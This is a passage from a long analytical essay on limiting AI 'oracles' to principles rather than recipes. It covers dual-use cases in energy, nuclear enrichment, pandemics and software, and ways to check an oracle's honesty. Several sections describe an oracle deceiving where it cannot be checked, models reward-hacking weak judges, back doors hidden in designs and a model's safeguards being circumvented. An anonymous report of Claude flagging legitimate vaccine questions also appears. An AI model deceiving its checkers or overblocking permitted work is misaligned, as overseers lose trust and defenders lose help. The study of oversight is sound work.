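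If such a material exists, chemists would still have to make it, and it would have to carry a large current in a strong magnetic field, which many superconductors can't. Then somebody would have to turn it into kilometres of wire. The ceramics discovered in 1986 are brittle, so manufacturers learned to grow them as a thin film on metal tape. CFS now builds its magnets from such tape, which lets it plan smaller and cheaper machines, according to POWER Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. It tested its first large magnet in 2021, 35 years after the discovery. For a biological material, a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Autonomous Materials Discovery and Optimization* (2023) put the usual time from discovery to commercial scale at 20 to 30 years.

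An estimate needs some invented numbers. Say that room-temperature superconducting wire would be worth 100 today and loses 5% of its value with each year of delay. Without the oracle, there is a 10% chance of having it in 40 years, worth 1.3. With a full answer, including the compound and the way to make wire from it, industry needs only 8 years to build factories, and the value is 66.3. With the theory alone, the work takes 20 years and succeeds with a probability of 70%:

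0.7 × 100 × 0.95²⁰ = 25.1.

The retained share is (25.1 − 1.3) / (66.3 − 1.3), or about 37%. If better automated laboratories cut the 20 years to 12, it rises to 56%. These shares are no better than those for a good drug target, but the theory would raise the expected value about nineteenfold, from 1.3 to 25.1. Another statement of how solar cells work would not raise the expected value for a solar manufacturer.

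### Nuclear technology and everything else

Almost nobody could do harm with a better way to saw silicon for solar panels, or with most answers about wind turbines, heat pumps, power lines and insulation. A very dense battery might burn violently, but petrol, which is sold at filling stations, already holds about ten times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. A blanket rule against recipes would therefore withhold nearly all the benefit to solar manufacturers and most of the value of an answer about superconductors, while protecting hardly anyone.

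The main exception is nuclear technology. Natural uranium is a mixture of a heavier and a slightly lighter kind, and a power station needs fuel with more of the lighter kind. Each centrifuge separates them only a little, so enrichment takes a long chain of centrifuges. With enough passes, the same machines can produce material for a bomb. The principle has been public for generations, but governments guard the designs, which are valuable even to a state. Pakistan's weapons programme probably saved years of work by using centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. The principles-only rule therefore works roughly as intended for centrifuges.

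Laser fusion is harder to sort. NIF exists largely to maintain America's nuclear weapons without test explosions, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) counts this among the benefits of ignition. Brunton's update lists a first-of-its-kind experiment for modernising the weapons stockpile alongside the record energy yield. Private companies work with the same laboratory. POWER Magazine's *Pacific Fusion Says Pulsed-Power Prototype Hits Milestone at National Lab* (2026) reports the company's July 2026 announcement about a prototype designed and built there. An answer that helps either weapons researchers or fusion companies compress fuel might help the other group too.

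Governments have sometimes kept even the principles secret. Lawson's criterion was classified for two years, although it contains no design, and the Soviet Union and the United States declassified the idea of compressing fuel with lasers only in 1971. An oracle that gave only principles would have published both in 1956. That probably would not have done any harm, because even people with the full resources of a state took a long time to make either idea work.

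A targeted rule could therefore cover only uranium enrichment, plutonium extraction and the parts of laser fusion that overlap with weapons. Being vague about these subjects would reveal little, since everybody already knows they are sensitive. Magnetic fusion would need some attention, because its neutrons could turn uranium placed beside the reactor into plutonium. But the oracle could fully answer a question about an alloy for the reactor's walls, including the furnace temperature.

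## Defences against attacks and outbreaks

People also hope an oracle would help them stop cyberattacks and epidemics. The most helpful details often describe the weakness itself, so a targeted rule that would not hinder a solar manufacturer could greatly hinder a security engineer or a vaccine designer.

A program may have five million lines of code, one of which copies an incoming message into memory without checking its length. To repair the program, a programmer has to change that line. If the oracle tells her only that some part of the program fails to check the length of what it receives, she knows what kind of mistake to look for but not where. She can switch off unneeded features, restrict who may connect, and start searching, but an attacker who heard the same warning could also search for the mistake.

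Other defences have the same problem.

| Defence | Warning that gives only the principle | What the defender can do | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | "Part of your program doesn't check message lengths." | Switch features off and search | The faulty line |
| Diagnostic test | "The new disease comes from a relative of the SARS virus." | Isolate the sick and adapt old tests | The virus's genetic sequence |
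| Vaccine | "Antibodies against the virus's outer spike protect people." | Choose a type of vaccine and book a factory | The sequence of the spike |
| Detector | "The intruders hide their messages in ordinary web traffic." | Watch the traffic more closely | The pattern that marks those messages |

Most of the actions in the third column are precautions, which are disruptive because they stop harmless things too. A hospital that disconnects its computers keeps out the intruder, but its doctors can't see test results. It might manage this for a day but not a year. If it had the missing detail, it could block the intruder and leave everything else running.

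### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each wrote a paper on altered forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on research that people could misuse. In December 2011, it recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. MDedge reports that it objected particularly to the methods sections. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the board also feared an accidental release of the viruses. The advice was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

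The shortened H5N1 papers would have been close to a principles-only answer. Their conclusion, that the virus could evolve to spread between mammals, was valuable by itself because nobody had known whether it could. A health minister deciding whether to stockpile vaccine could act on that conclusion without knowing the mutations. But a laboratory that sequences viruses from sick poultry needs to know which mutations matter to tell an alarming sample from an ordinary one.

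The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and the choice of vaccine strains. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to withhold information about their health.

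The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and they also doubted its benefits. Natural viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, so laboratories watching for the published mutations might miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

This last objection affects the estimate of the retained share. If the laboratories can't use the list of mutations in time, the paper keeps most of its value for them without it. If surveillance improves, removing the list takes away more of that value. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published an inventory of genetic changes in H5N1 for laboratories to compare with their samples, so there was at least some demand for the details.

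In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credits the board's change of mind to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health, including how few mutations separated a key protein in circulating viruses from one that supports airborne spread. That information made the case for surveillance much more urgent, though it contains no recipe.

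The reversal was also less complete than the votes suggest. The board was judging different manuscripts from those it had seen in December, and it still said that Fouchier should not add information that would let someone build a highly lethal, airborne virus. In effect, it went from opposing the publication of any methods to opposing only those needed to complete such a virus. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* lists the health secretary's agreement on 20 April, and both journals had published by the end of June.

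### A withheld sequence and a published one

The next year, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department reported a new botulinum toxin. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis and are among the most poisonous substances known. Scientists had recognised seven types, A to G, and doctors treat victims with antitoxins made against them. The bacteria Barash and Arnon found in a baby with botulism made a toxin that the standard antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They called it type H and withheld its genetic sequence when they published the discovery, because they believed there was no treatment.

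The sequence became public at the end of 2014. The toxin was a hybrid, with some parts resembling type F and others type A. In 2015, CDC scientists reported tests showing that the existing type A antitoxin neutralised it.

The withheld sequence was therefore reassuring. A specialist who had seen it in 2013 would have noticed its resemblance to type A and had good reason to test the type A antitoxin again. Barash and Arnon withheld the sequence because of a danger that would have looked smaller had they published it. They were being careful given what they knew, and publishing would have been a gamble if they had been right about the danger. An oracle that already knew the truth could have avoided the dilemma by saying only "The type A antitoxin works". That verdict would have been more useful to a doctor than the whole sequence.

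On 11 January 2020, the Australian virologist Edward Holmes posted the sequence of a new coronavirus from Wuhan on behalf of Zhang Yongzhen, whose team in Shanghai had obtained it about six days earlier. The company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design on 13 January. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 65 days after Holmes posted the sequence.

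The designers could move so fast because they already knew the principle. The virus's spike changes shape as it enters a cell, and earlier work on a related virus had shown that a vaccine works better if two small changes lock the spike in its original shape. They still needed the sequence to know which spike to lock. Before 11 January, the sequence was almost all they lacked, and restating the principle would not have helped them.

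A group in Berlin led by Christian Drosten got further without the sequence. After reports of a SARS-like virus, the group assumed it was closely related to SARS and designed several candidate tests from the sequences of SARS and related bat viruses. When the new virus's sequence appeared, the group checked which tests matched, and the World Health Organization (WHO) published the group's method on 13 January. So "a relative of SARS" was a useful principle for one of the best-prepared laboratories in the world, but the group still needed the sequence to choose among its candidate tests.

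Other countries could eventually have sequenced the virus themselves, once they had infected travellers to take samples from. The cost of withholding the sequence would have been the delay, and delay is far more expensive in an epidemic than in drug development. If cases double every d days, a delay of t days multiplies them by

2^(t/d).

If infections double every five days, a country that gets its test ten days late has four times as many infected people to find when it starts testing. The drug in the earlier example lost 5% of its value for each year of delay, but a test for a new epidemic can lose more than that in a day.

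### Flaws in software

AI has made it much cheaper to turn a general warning about software into a repair. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that searched the programs and wrote patches without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

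At that price, a defender who has only a principle can afford to look for the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being told the faulty line is worth 100 to a company and having no answer is worth 20. A warning that names the program and the kind of mistake gives the company an 80% chance of repairing it within a week, by which time the repair is worth 95. Ignoring the small cost, the warning is worth

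0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80,

and the retained share is (80 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 75%. It would have been far lower when the search took an expert several months. The contest is only a rough guide, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but later models are also much better at the work.

Attackers can use the same tools, so the warning has become more useful to them too. Anthropic therefore limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, when it introduced the model in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, such as those that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and patch weaknesses before others found them. The next model, Mythos 5, also went to a limited group of defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Defense One (2026).

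Anthropic privately gave the software's maintainers full details of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. It publicly described some that they had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many of the others, the public got roughly a verdict, with the details to follow. Anthropic published only a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic had written it by the time it published the hash.

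This kind of secrecy has to end when the patch comes out, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one and see what changed. From then on, it is a race between the people installing the patch and the people studying it. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched computers install it every ten days. The fraction still exposed after t days is

0.5^(t/10).

If attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an attack, about 12% of computers are still exposed when the attack is ready. If AI helps them finish in three days, 81% are still exposed. An oracle that described the patch only in principle would not solve this, because computers need the actual code. The oracle could do more good by finding a way for everyone to install patches faster.

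### The hantavirus outbreak

The MV Hondius, an expedition ship, left Argentina on 1 April 2026 with almost 150 people aboard. Several passengers fell ill, and on 2 May tests first linked one case to a hantavirus, a kind of virus that people usually catch from rodents. This one, the Andes virus, can also pass between people. By early June, it had infected 11 passengers and killed three, according to HealthDay's *Amid Ebola, Hantavirus Outbreaks, Democrats Decry Trump's Health Cuts* (2026).

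During the outbreak, an unconfirmed claim circulated that restrictions on AI models had hindered researchers at the CDC. If true, it would be an important example of a safety rule getting in the way of a defence, but it deserves little weight without a named researcher or an account of what the models refused to do.

The evidence is much weaker. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, an online discussion from May, an anonymous user reports that Claude answered questions about the virus but flagged the conversation when the user asked about developing a vaccine. Nobody can check what the user typed. The report is at least plausible, because methods for making vaccines are dual-use, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio notes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

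The CDC's response drew criticism for other reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *The CDC is not even a player* (2026) reports that the agency's absence in the first week surprised experts, while the WHO took the lead. The agency had lost scientists to layoffs, and the Trump administration was withdrawing from the WHO. The CDC sent a team to meet the ship and issued its first alert to American doctors only on 8 May or shortly before.

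A vaccine design from an AI model would probably not have changed the hantavirus outbreak. Even the coronavirus vaccine took 65 days to reach its first volunteer and most of a year to get through trials. Officials contained the hantavirus outbreak by quarantining and monitoring people who might have caught the virus, and it was over by late June.

### Defences that need no sequence

Some defences block a whole class of attacks, so the defender doesn't need to know which attack is coming. Quarantine, for example, works against most diseases that pass between people, and a country can start it before anyone has sequenced the virus. Such defences are the best reply to the claim that defences consist of details.

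But even for quarantine, a ministry needs to know how many days it should last. Exposed people have to stay apart until they can no longer fall ill, which takes 42 days for the Andes virus (Jetelina, 2026, *The irony of the hantavirus quarantine*). A ministry that knew only the principle might have copied the 14 days that many countries used for COVID-19 and sent some passengers home too early. It could also have chosen 100 days to be safe, causing great hardship to healthy people.

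*Memory-safe languages*, such as Rust and Java, are a broad defence for software because they stop a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. In these languages, the unchecked message in the first example would cause an error but not let an attacker take control. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each traced about 70% of their serious flaws to memory errors.

Rewriting all old software would take decades, but Google made Android, its phone system, safer by writing most new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The old code became safer too, because programmers kept fixing its flaws and added few new ones. The principle is to write new code safely and leave the old code in place, and knowing it would have saved many companies from attempting a hopeless rewrite.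 An experienced team needs little else from an oracle, since the languages and their manuals are public.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent every kind of mistake. In 2021, attackers could take over servers through Log4j, a widely used component written in Java, which is memory-safe. Its programmers had let it treat parts of ordinary messages as commands, a mistake that memory checks don't prevent. Defenders needed a patch for Log4j and a list of every program that contained it.

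For diseases that spread through the air, the equivalent is cleaner air. Engineers often estimate the risk in a room with the Wells–Riley equation,

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q).

P is the chance that a person in the room catches the disease, and I is the number of infectious people there. Each infectious person breathes out q doses an hour, where one dose is enough to infect about 63% of the people who inhale it. Everyone breathes p cubic metres of air an hour for t hours, and the room receives Q cubic metres of clean air an hour.

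A classroom of 200 cubic metres has one infectious child, who gives off 25 doses an hour. Another child breathes half a cubic metre an hour and stays for six hours. If clean air replaces the room's air once an hour, Q is 200 and the second child's risk is about 31%. With six changes an hour, Q is 1,200 and the risk falls to 6%. Only q in the equation depends on the disease, and more clean air reduces the risk whatever q is. A school could therefore install better ventilation years before anyone had heard of the virus.

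Whether ventilation is enough still depends on q. If the child had a disease as contagious as measles and gave off 500 doses an hour, six air changes would leave the risk at 71%. The school would then have to close or vaccinate the children, and it would need only a single number from an oracle to know this.

Germicidal light needs even more care. Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of nearly all microbes, so an oracle could recommend it without naming a disease, but a school told only to "use ultraviolet light" could injure its pupils. The usual lamps shine at about 254 nanometres, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them at the air near the ceiling. Light at about 222 nanometres barely gets past the dead outer layer of the skin, so lamps could shine it on people, within dose limits. These lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so the room also needs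 ventilation.

Broad defences also depend on details, such as a quarantine period, a ventilation rate or the wavelength of a lamp, but these are of almost no use to an attacker. The oracle could state all of them under a rule that targeted only dangerous details, so only a blanket rule against giving details would weaken these defences.

That is a good reason to ask an oracle about broad defences first, but they can't replace specific ones. Cleaner air does little against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, and it doesn't treat anyone who is already ill. In spring 2026, an Ebola strain called Bundibugyo was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, with no proven vaccine or treatment. Doctors there needed the kind of specific answer that a targeted rule might withhold.

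### Giving the details only to vetted defenders

An operator could instead give the principle to everyone and the details only to people it has checked. Members of the H5N1 board disagreed about Fouchier's paper, but all wanted a secure way to share such details with people who needed them for public health. The board recognised that this raised difficult legal questions and did not have a system ready.

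*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) applies the idea to AI. Many questions could be harmless or harmful depending on who is asking and why, so a model that sees only the words will refuse some legitimate users and help some attackers. The paper proposes that the system identify these questions and obtain verified information about the user before deciding how to respond. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar case in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. He wanted companies to let trusted people, such as biologists at MIT, use unfiltered models while everyone else used filtered ones.

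By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had programmes of this kind, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI started one, Rosalind Biodefense, in May. It gives vetted developers and some government partners a model specialised in biology, for work such as early detection and the design of treatments, according to Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (2026). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using the model to work on vaccines against the Bundibugyo strain. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and Google DeepMind plans to provide trusted access to its models there, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

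A defender who passes the checks gets the full answer, so her retained share is 1. The losses fall on people the operator wrongly turns away, and the danger comes from those it wrongly lets in. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them with bad intentions, and the checks catch 95% of the bad applicants but also reject 5% of the good ones. About 500 honest researchers then lose the details, whereas a rule without exceptions would have withheld them from all 9,990. The expected number of attackers who get through is 0.5. That might be acceptable for flaws in a web browser but not for a weapon that could kill millions.

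People who pass the checks can also change sides or make mistakes. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the details in a year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.999^n.

If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 2% for a group of 20 and 63% for a group of 1,000. Some leaks would come from the kind of people vetting is meant to approve. Khan had access to the centrifuge designs because he worked for a Dutch contractor. The FBI concluded that an army scientist who worked on anthrax defences sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though he died before any trial. The most dangerous details could be shared only with a very small group, so most defenders would still have to work from principles.

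The choice of whom to trust can also depend on things other than safety. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. An industry source quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that such a blunt restriction can hurt defenders and slow patching, partly because security teams employ people from many countries. Newsday reports that when the ban ended about two and a half weeks later, Fable 5 became available to the public again, but Mythos 5 went only to American organisations the government had approved.

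Nationality is a poor test of who is defending against disease. Bird flu circulates widely in Asia, and the people closest to an Ebola outbreak may work in a small Congolese hospital that no American agency has vetted. The majority on the H5N1 board worried about this in 2012, arguing that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries freely exchanging information. An operator that relied on vetting would have to check such hospitals before an outbreak, since a week of paperwork during one could double the number of cases.

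In a few defences, no person needs to see the details. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences. The Belfer Center proposes requiring this, along with checks on the customer, for every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. The list is hazardous if anyone can read it. SecureDNA, a free screening system, compares orders with its list in encrypted form, which hides the list from the company and the order from SecureDNA. An oracle could add sequences to such a list even if the rule forbade it to tell them to anyone. The same method could work for a program that recognises computer intrusions, but not for a vaccine, because the people who make and test it have to know what is in it.

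## Whether an answer without details can still be checked

The retained share compares a principle with a full answer, assuming both are true. But a reader who isn't sure the oracle is honest also uses the details to check whether it is. Without them, she is less able to catch a false answer, and the retained share doesn't include that loss.

The research group from the first calculation had a 60% chance of completing the work from a true principle. Say that it also thinks the oracle's principle is 80% likely to be true. It works for three years and fails. A true principle would have led to failure 40% of the time, and a false one always would, so the chance that the principle was true is now

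(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1) = 62%.

After three years, the group has learned fairly little about the oracle. Honest full instructions work 95% of the time, so if the oracle had given full instructions and they had failed, the chance that they were honest would have fallen to 17%, perhaps within weeks. The group would then have had good reason to doubt the oracle's other answers too.

### What the details let people check

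A program can check every step of a formal proof. A proof sketch leaves gaps for the reader to fill, and a gap can contain a false claim. Mathematicians miss mistakes even in complete proofs written in ordinary prose. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later. A sketch is harder still to judge, because every step it states may be correct even though the proof is incomplete. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from its user studies and found that 57 contained a wrong step, while another 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete.

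Specific answers are also easier to check in medicine. If the oracle names a molecule, a laboratory can make it and see within weeks whether it slows the growth of cancer cells. If the oracle says only that blocking a certain protein stops the disease, a failed experiment is weak evidence against the claim, because the drug may have missed the protein or the dose may have been too low.

The date and the number are the most important details for checking a forecast. "Spain's unemployment rate will be above 12% in March" can be checked by summer, but "jobs will become harder to find" can seem true whatever happens. The rule allows dated forecasts, but an operator who made every number vague to be safe would lose one of the easiest ways to score the oracle.

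Accurate forecasts are limited evidence that an oracle's other answers are true, because a deceptive oracle could be accurate wherever people can check and lie where they can't. The usual solution is surprise inspections. If the oracle can't tell which of its recipes people will try out, it takes a risk with every false one. The rule makes inspections harder, because the oracle knows that a large class of its answers will never contain enough detail to test directly.

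### The 2012 advice on choosing questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracles recommends asking specific questions and preferring answers that people can check, reverse and understand. One of its examples is a bulldozer. An engineer with complete drawings for a new bulldozer can compare them with existing models, ask what each part is for, and notice an unnecessary radio receiver. If the machine behaves oddly on a test site, the driver can switch it off and the factory can go back to the old model. If the oracle gives only the principle that a vibrating blade needs less force to cut through soil, the engineer has almost nothing to inspect.

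Only some of this advice requires details. People understand an answer largely through its principle, and whether they can reverse a decision depends on how they use the answer. Checking an answer, though, often requires its details. Someone who followed the advice would want both the principle and the recipe, but the rule excludes the recipe.

The 2012 advice protects honest readers from a deceptive oracle, while a principles-only rule protects everyone else from readers who would misuse an honest oracle's answers. The two conflict for an operator who fears both dangers. The conflict is worst for subjects such as viruses, where a virologist checking the oracle's claim may need the exact sequence that an attacker wants.

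### How much choice the oracle has

A vague question has many acceptable answers. If a beekeeper asks why her bees died, "mites", "pesticides" and "a hard winter" may all be true. An oracle that gives her one general statement can choose which of these to tell her, and its choice affects what she does next.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, studies a kind of question for which this freedom can be described exactly. Suppose a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle says 10%, they hold back and the chance is 10%, but if it says 90%, they invest and the chance is 90%. Either answer would be accurate, so by choosing between them the oracle also chooses the company's chance of success.

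Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, which a rule fixes in advance. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the oracle reports the set C. The oracle has to report the smallest set for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

This set contains exactly the probabilities that could come about if readers acted on all or part of it. Heitzig also proves a simpler result for oracles that report a range. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the chance of success with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value reached by repeatedly asking what the chance would be if the last answer were announced. With his figures for single forecasts, the chance is 40% with no forecast. Announcing 40% would bring about 31%, announcing 31% would bring about 23%, and so on down to 10%. If the conditions hold, the oracle would report "between 10% and 40%".

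These results concern only predictions that affect their own outcome. For any other question about a probability, the set shrinks to a single number and the oracle has nothing to choose. Phosphate forms a crust on lead whether or not people have heard that it does, so Heitzig's theorems don't apply to that principle. But the founder's case is a useful analogy. The founder's range is vaguer than a single number, yet it leaves the oracle less choice because people fixed the rule beforehand. Similarly, the beekeeper can ask which single cause she could have removed to save the most bees. That question has one right answer, which is still a principle.

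### Short answers have less room for hidden influence

Principles are also safer than recipes, because a dishonest oracle could hide a back door much more easily in a long design than in a short principle. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among a thousand draft laws carries about ten. By an old estimate of the mathematician Claude Shannon, English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so a principle of a hundred letters carries about a hundred bits and a 300-page design about 600,000. And if engineers design the bulldozer themselves from the principle of the vibrating blade, they choose every part, so no unexplained receiver gets in.

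This protection is weaker if the engineers give the job to AI agents, and weaker still if the agents are copies of the oracle. A one-bit answer can also do great harm when enough depends on it, which was Bob's objection to an oracle that only picks between two policies. On balance, an operator who distrusts the oracle has some reason to prefer a principle that people complete by hand to a design that nobody can fully inspect, though a design that people can fully inspect is better than either.

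### Training models to give checkable answers

Training might also make answers easier to inspect. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, each time retraining the verifier on a mixture of solutions that included the prover's latest deceptive ones.

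They also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. People judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the model it started from, although the prover solved many more problems. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but failed when it had a ten-thousandth or an equal amount.

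The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, 60% compared with 80% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee avoided it by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that a weaker model could check it, keeping the same final answer. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a prover trained much like the 2024 one. Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

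Both experiments made the steps of a solution clearer, but every solution included all its steps. The results are good evidence that a strong system can write for a weaker reader, but because the solutions were complete, they provide no evidence that the reader can check an answer whose steps are missing.

### Debate

Another approach is to have a second AI look for the mistake. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life". People chose once before and once after reading an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5. In the debates, two copies of the model each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the two statements,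 accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

An oracle that answers alone is like that single adviser, so the result supports adding a rival. But 57.6% is only modestly better than tossing a coin. Groups of people whose votes were weighted reached 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance.

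In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) rewarded a model for mathematical solutions that a weaker judge model accepted. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Debate with a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for much longer. Training with the true answers, which nobody has for a new discovery, reached 77.3%.

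The critic had to keep its objections to at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues note that the limit also stops the critic from explaining itself fully. An oracle's operator faces the same trade-off, since extra words give a judge more to check but can also mislead it.

It is unclear how well debate would work with a superintelligence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate did best, but every kind succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

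### Proofs that only a machine reads

Lean can check a proof that nobody reads, but people still have to review its theorem and definitions. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents software that picks out the items that need this review. In one example, it cut the number of items to review by 93.8%, to 14.

Those 14 items matter a great deal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including statements that are true only because their conditions can never hold. For example, "Every even prime above ten is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes above ten. The checker can also fail. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemical paper, reports that Lean approved invalid proofs, including a widely publicised "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences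 of whole numbers.

In pure mathematics, an operator can largely avoid the conflict between checking an answer and withholding its details by having a trusted program check a proof, then keeping the proof secret. But the program certifies only the theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that the readable argument beside a correct Lean proof may be wrong if the translation between them is unfaithful. If an oracle released a certified theorem with a page of key ideas, readers could trust the theorem but would still have to check the ideas.

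### Why a convincing answer is weak evidence

Readers who can't check an answer may judge it by how persuasive it sounds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show why this is unwise. Across 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to change survey participants' views or get them to donate to charity. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

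The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People changed their views more in conversations with more factual claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but people may act on a changed view before it fades.

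The experts in this study were the persuaders, so it doesn't show that an AI could convince a virologist of something false about viruses. But it means that details protect only readers who check them. Someone who reads forty plausible facts without checking them may be easier to mislead than someone who reads one sentence.

### Replacing a withheld detail

An operator who has to withhold a detail can sometimes find another way to check the answer. These questions go from the substitutes that expose least to those that expose most:

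1. Can a program check the full answer? If so, the operator can publish the claim with a zero-knowledge proof.
2. Does the principle predict something that readers can observe without the recipe? If so, they can test the prediction before they rely on the principle.
3. Is there an outside checker whom the operator can trust with everything? If so, the checker can read the full answer and report only whether it is sound.

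The first substitute, which relies on checking software, works for theorems, code and designs such as Google's quantum circuits, provided the software has no bugs. It can't show that a drug works, because no program can check what happens in a patient.

Many scientific principles can be checked by testing their predictions. Suppose an oracle tells a chemist that phosphate protects lead pipes. If that's true, towns whose water naturally contains more phosphate should, other things being equal, have less lead in their tap water. If she initially gives the principle a 50% chance of being true, and thinks this pattern is 90% likely if it is true and 30% likely if it isn't, finding the pattern raises the chance to 75%. Confirming a second, independent prediction of the same strength would raise it to 90%. She should choose the predictions herself, because a dishonest oracle could suggest ones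 that would hold even if its principle were false.

For the third, the checker could be a rival AI. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show how little a judge then needs to see. One AI writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other either accepts them all or points to a wrong one. The judge reads which step the second AI chose, then checks that step's output against its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most

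log₂(s) + 3

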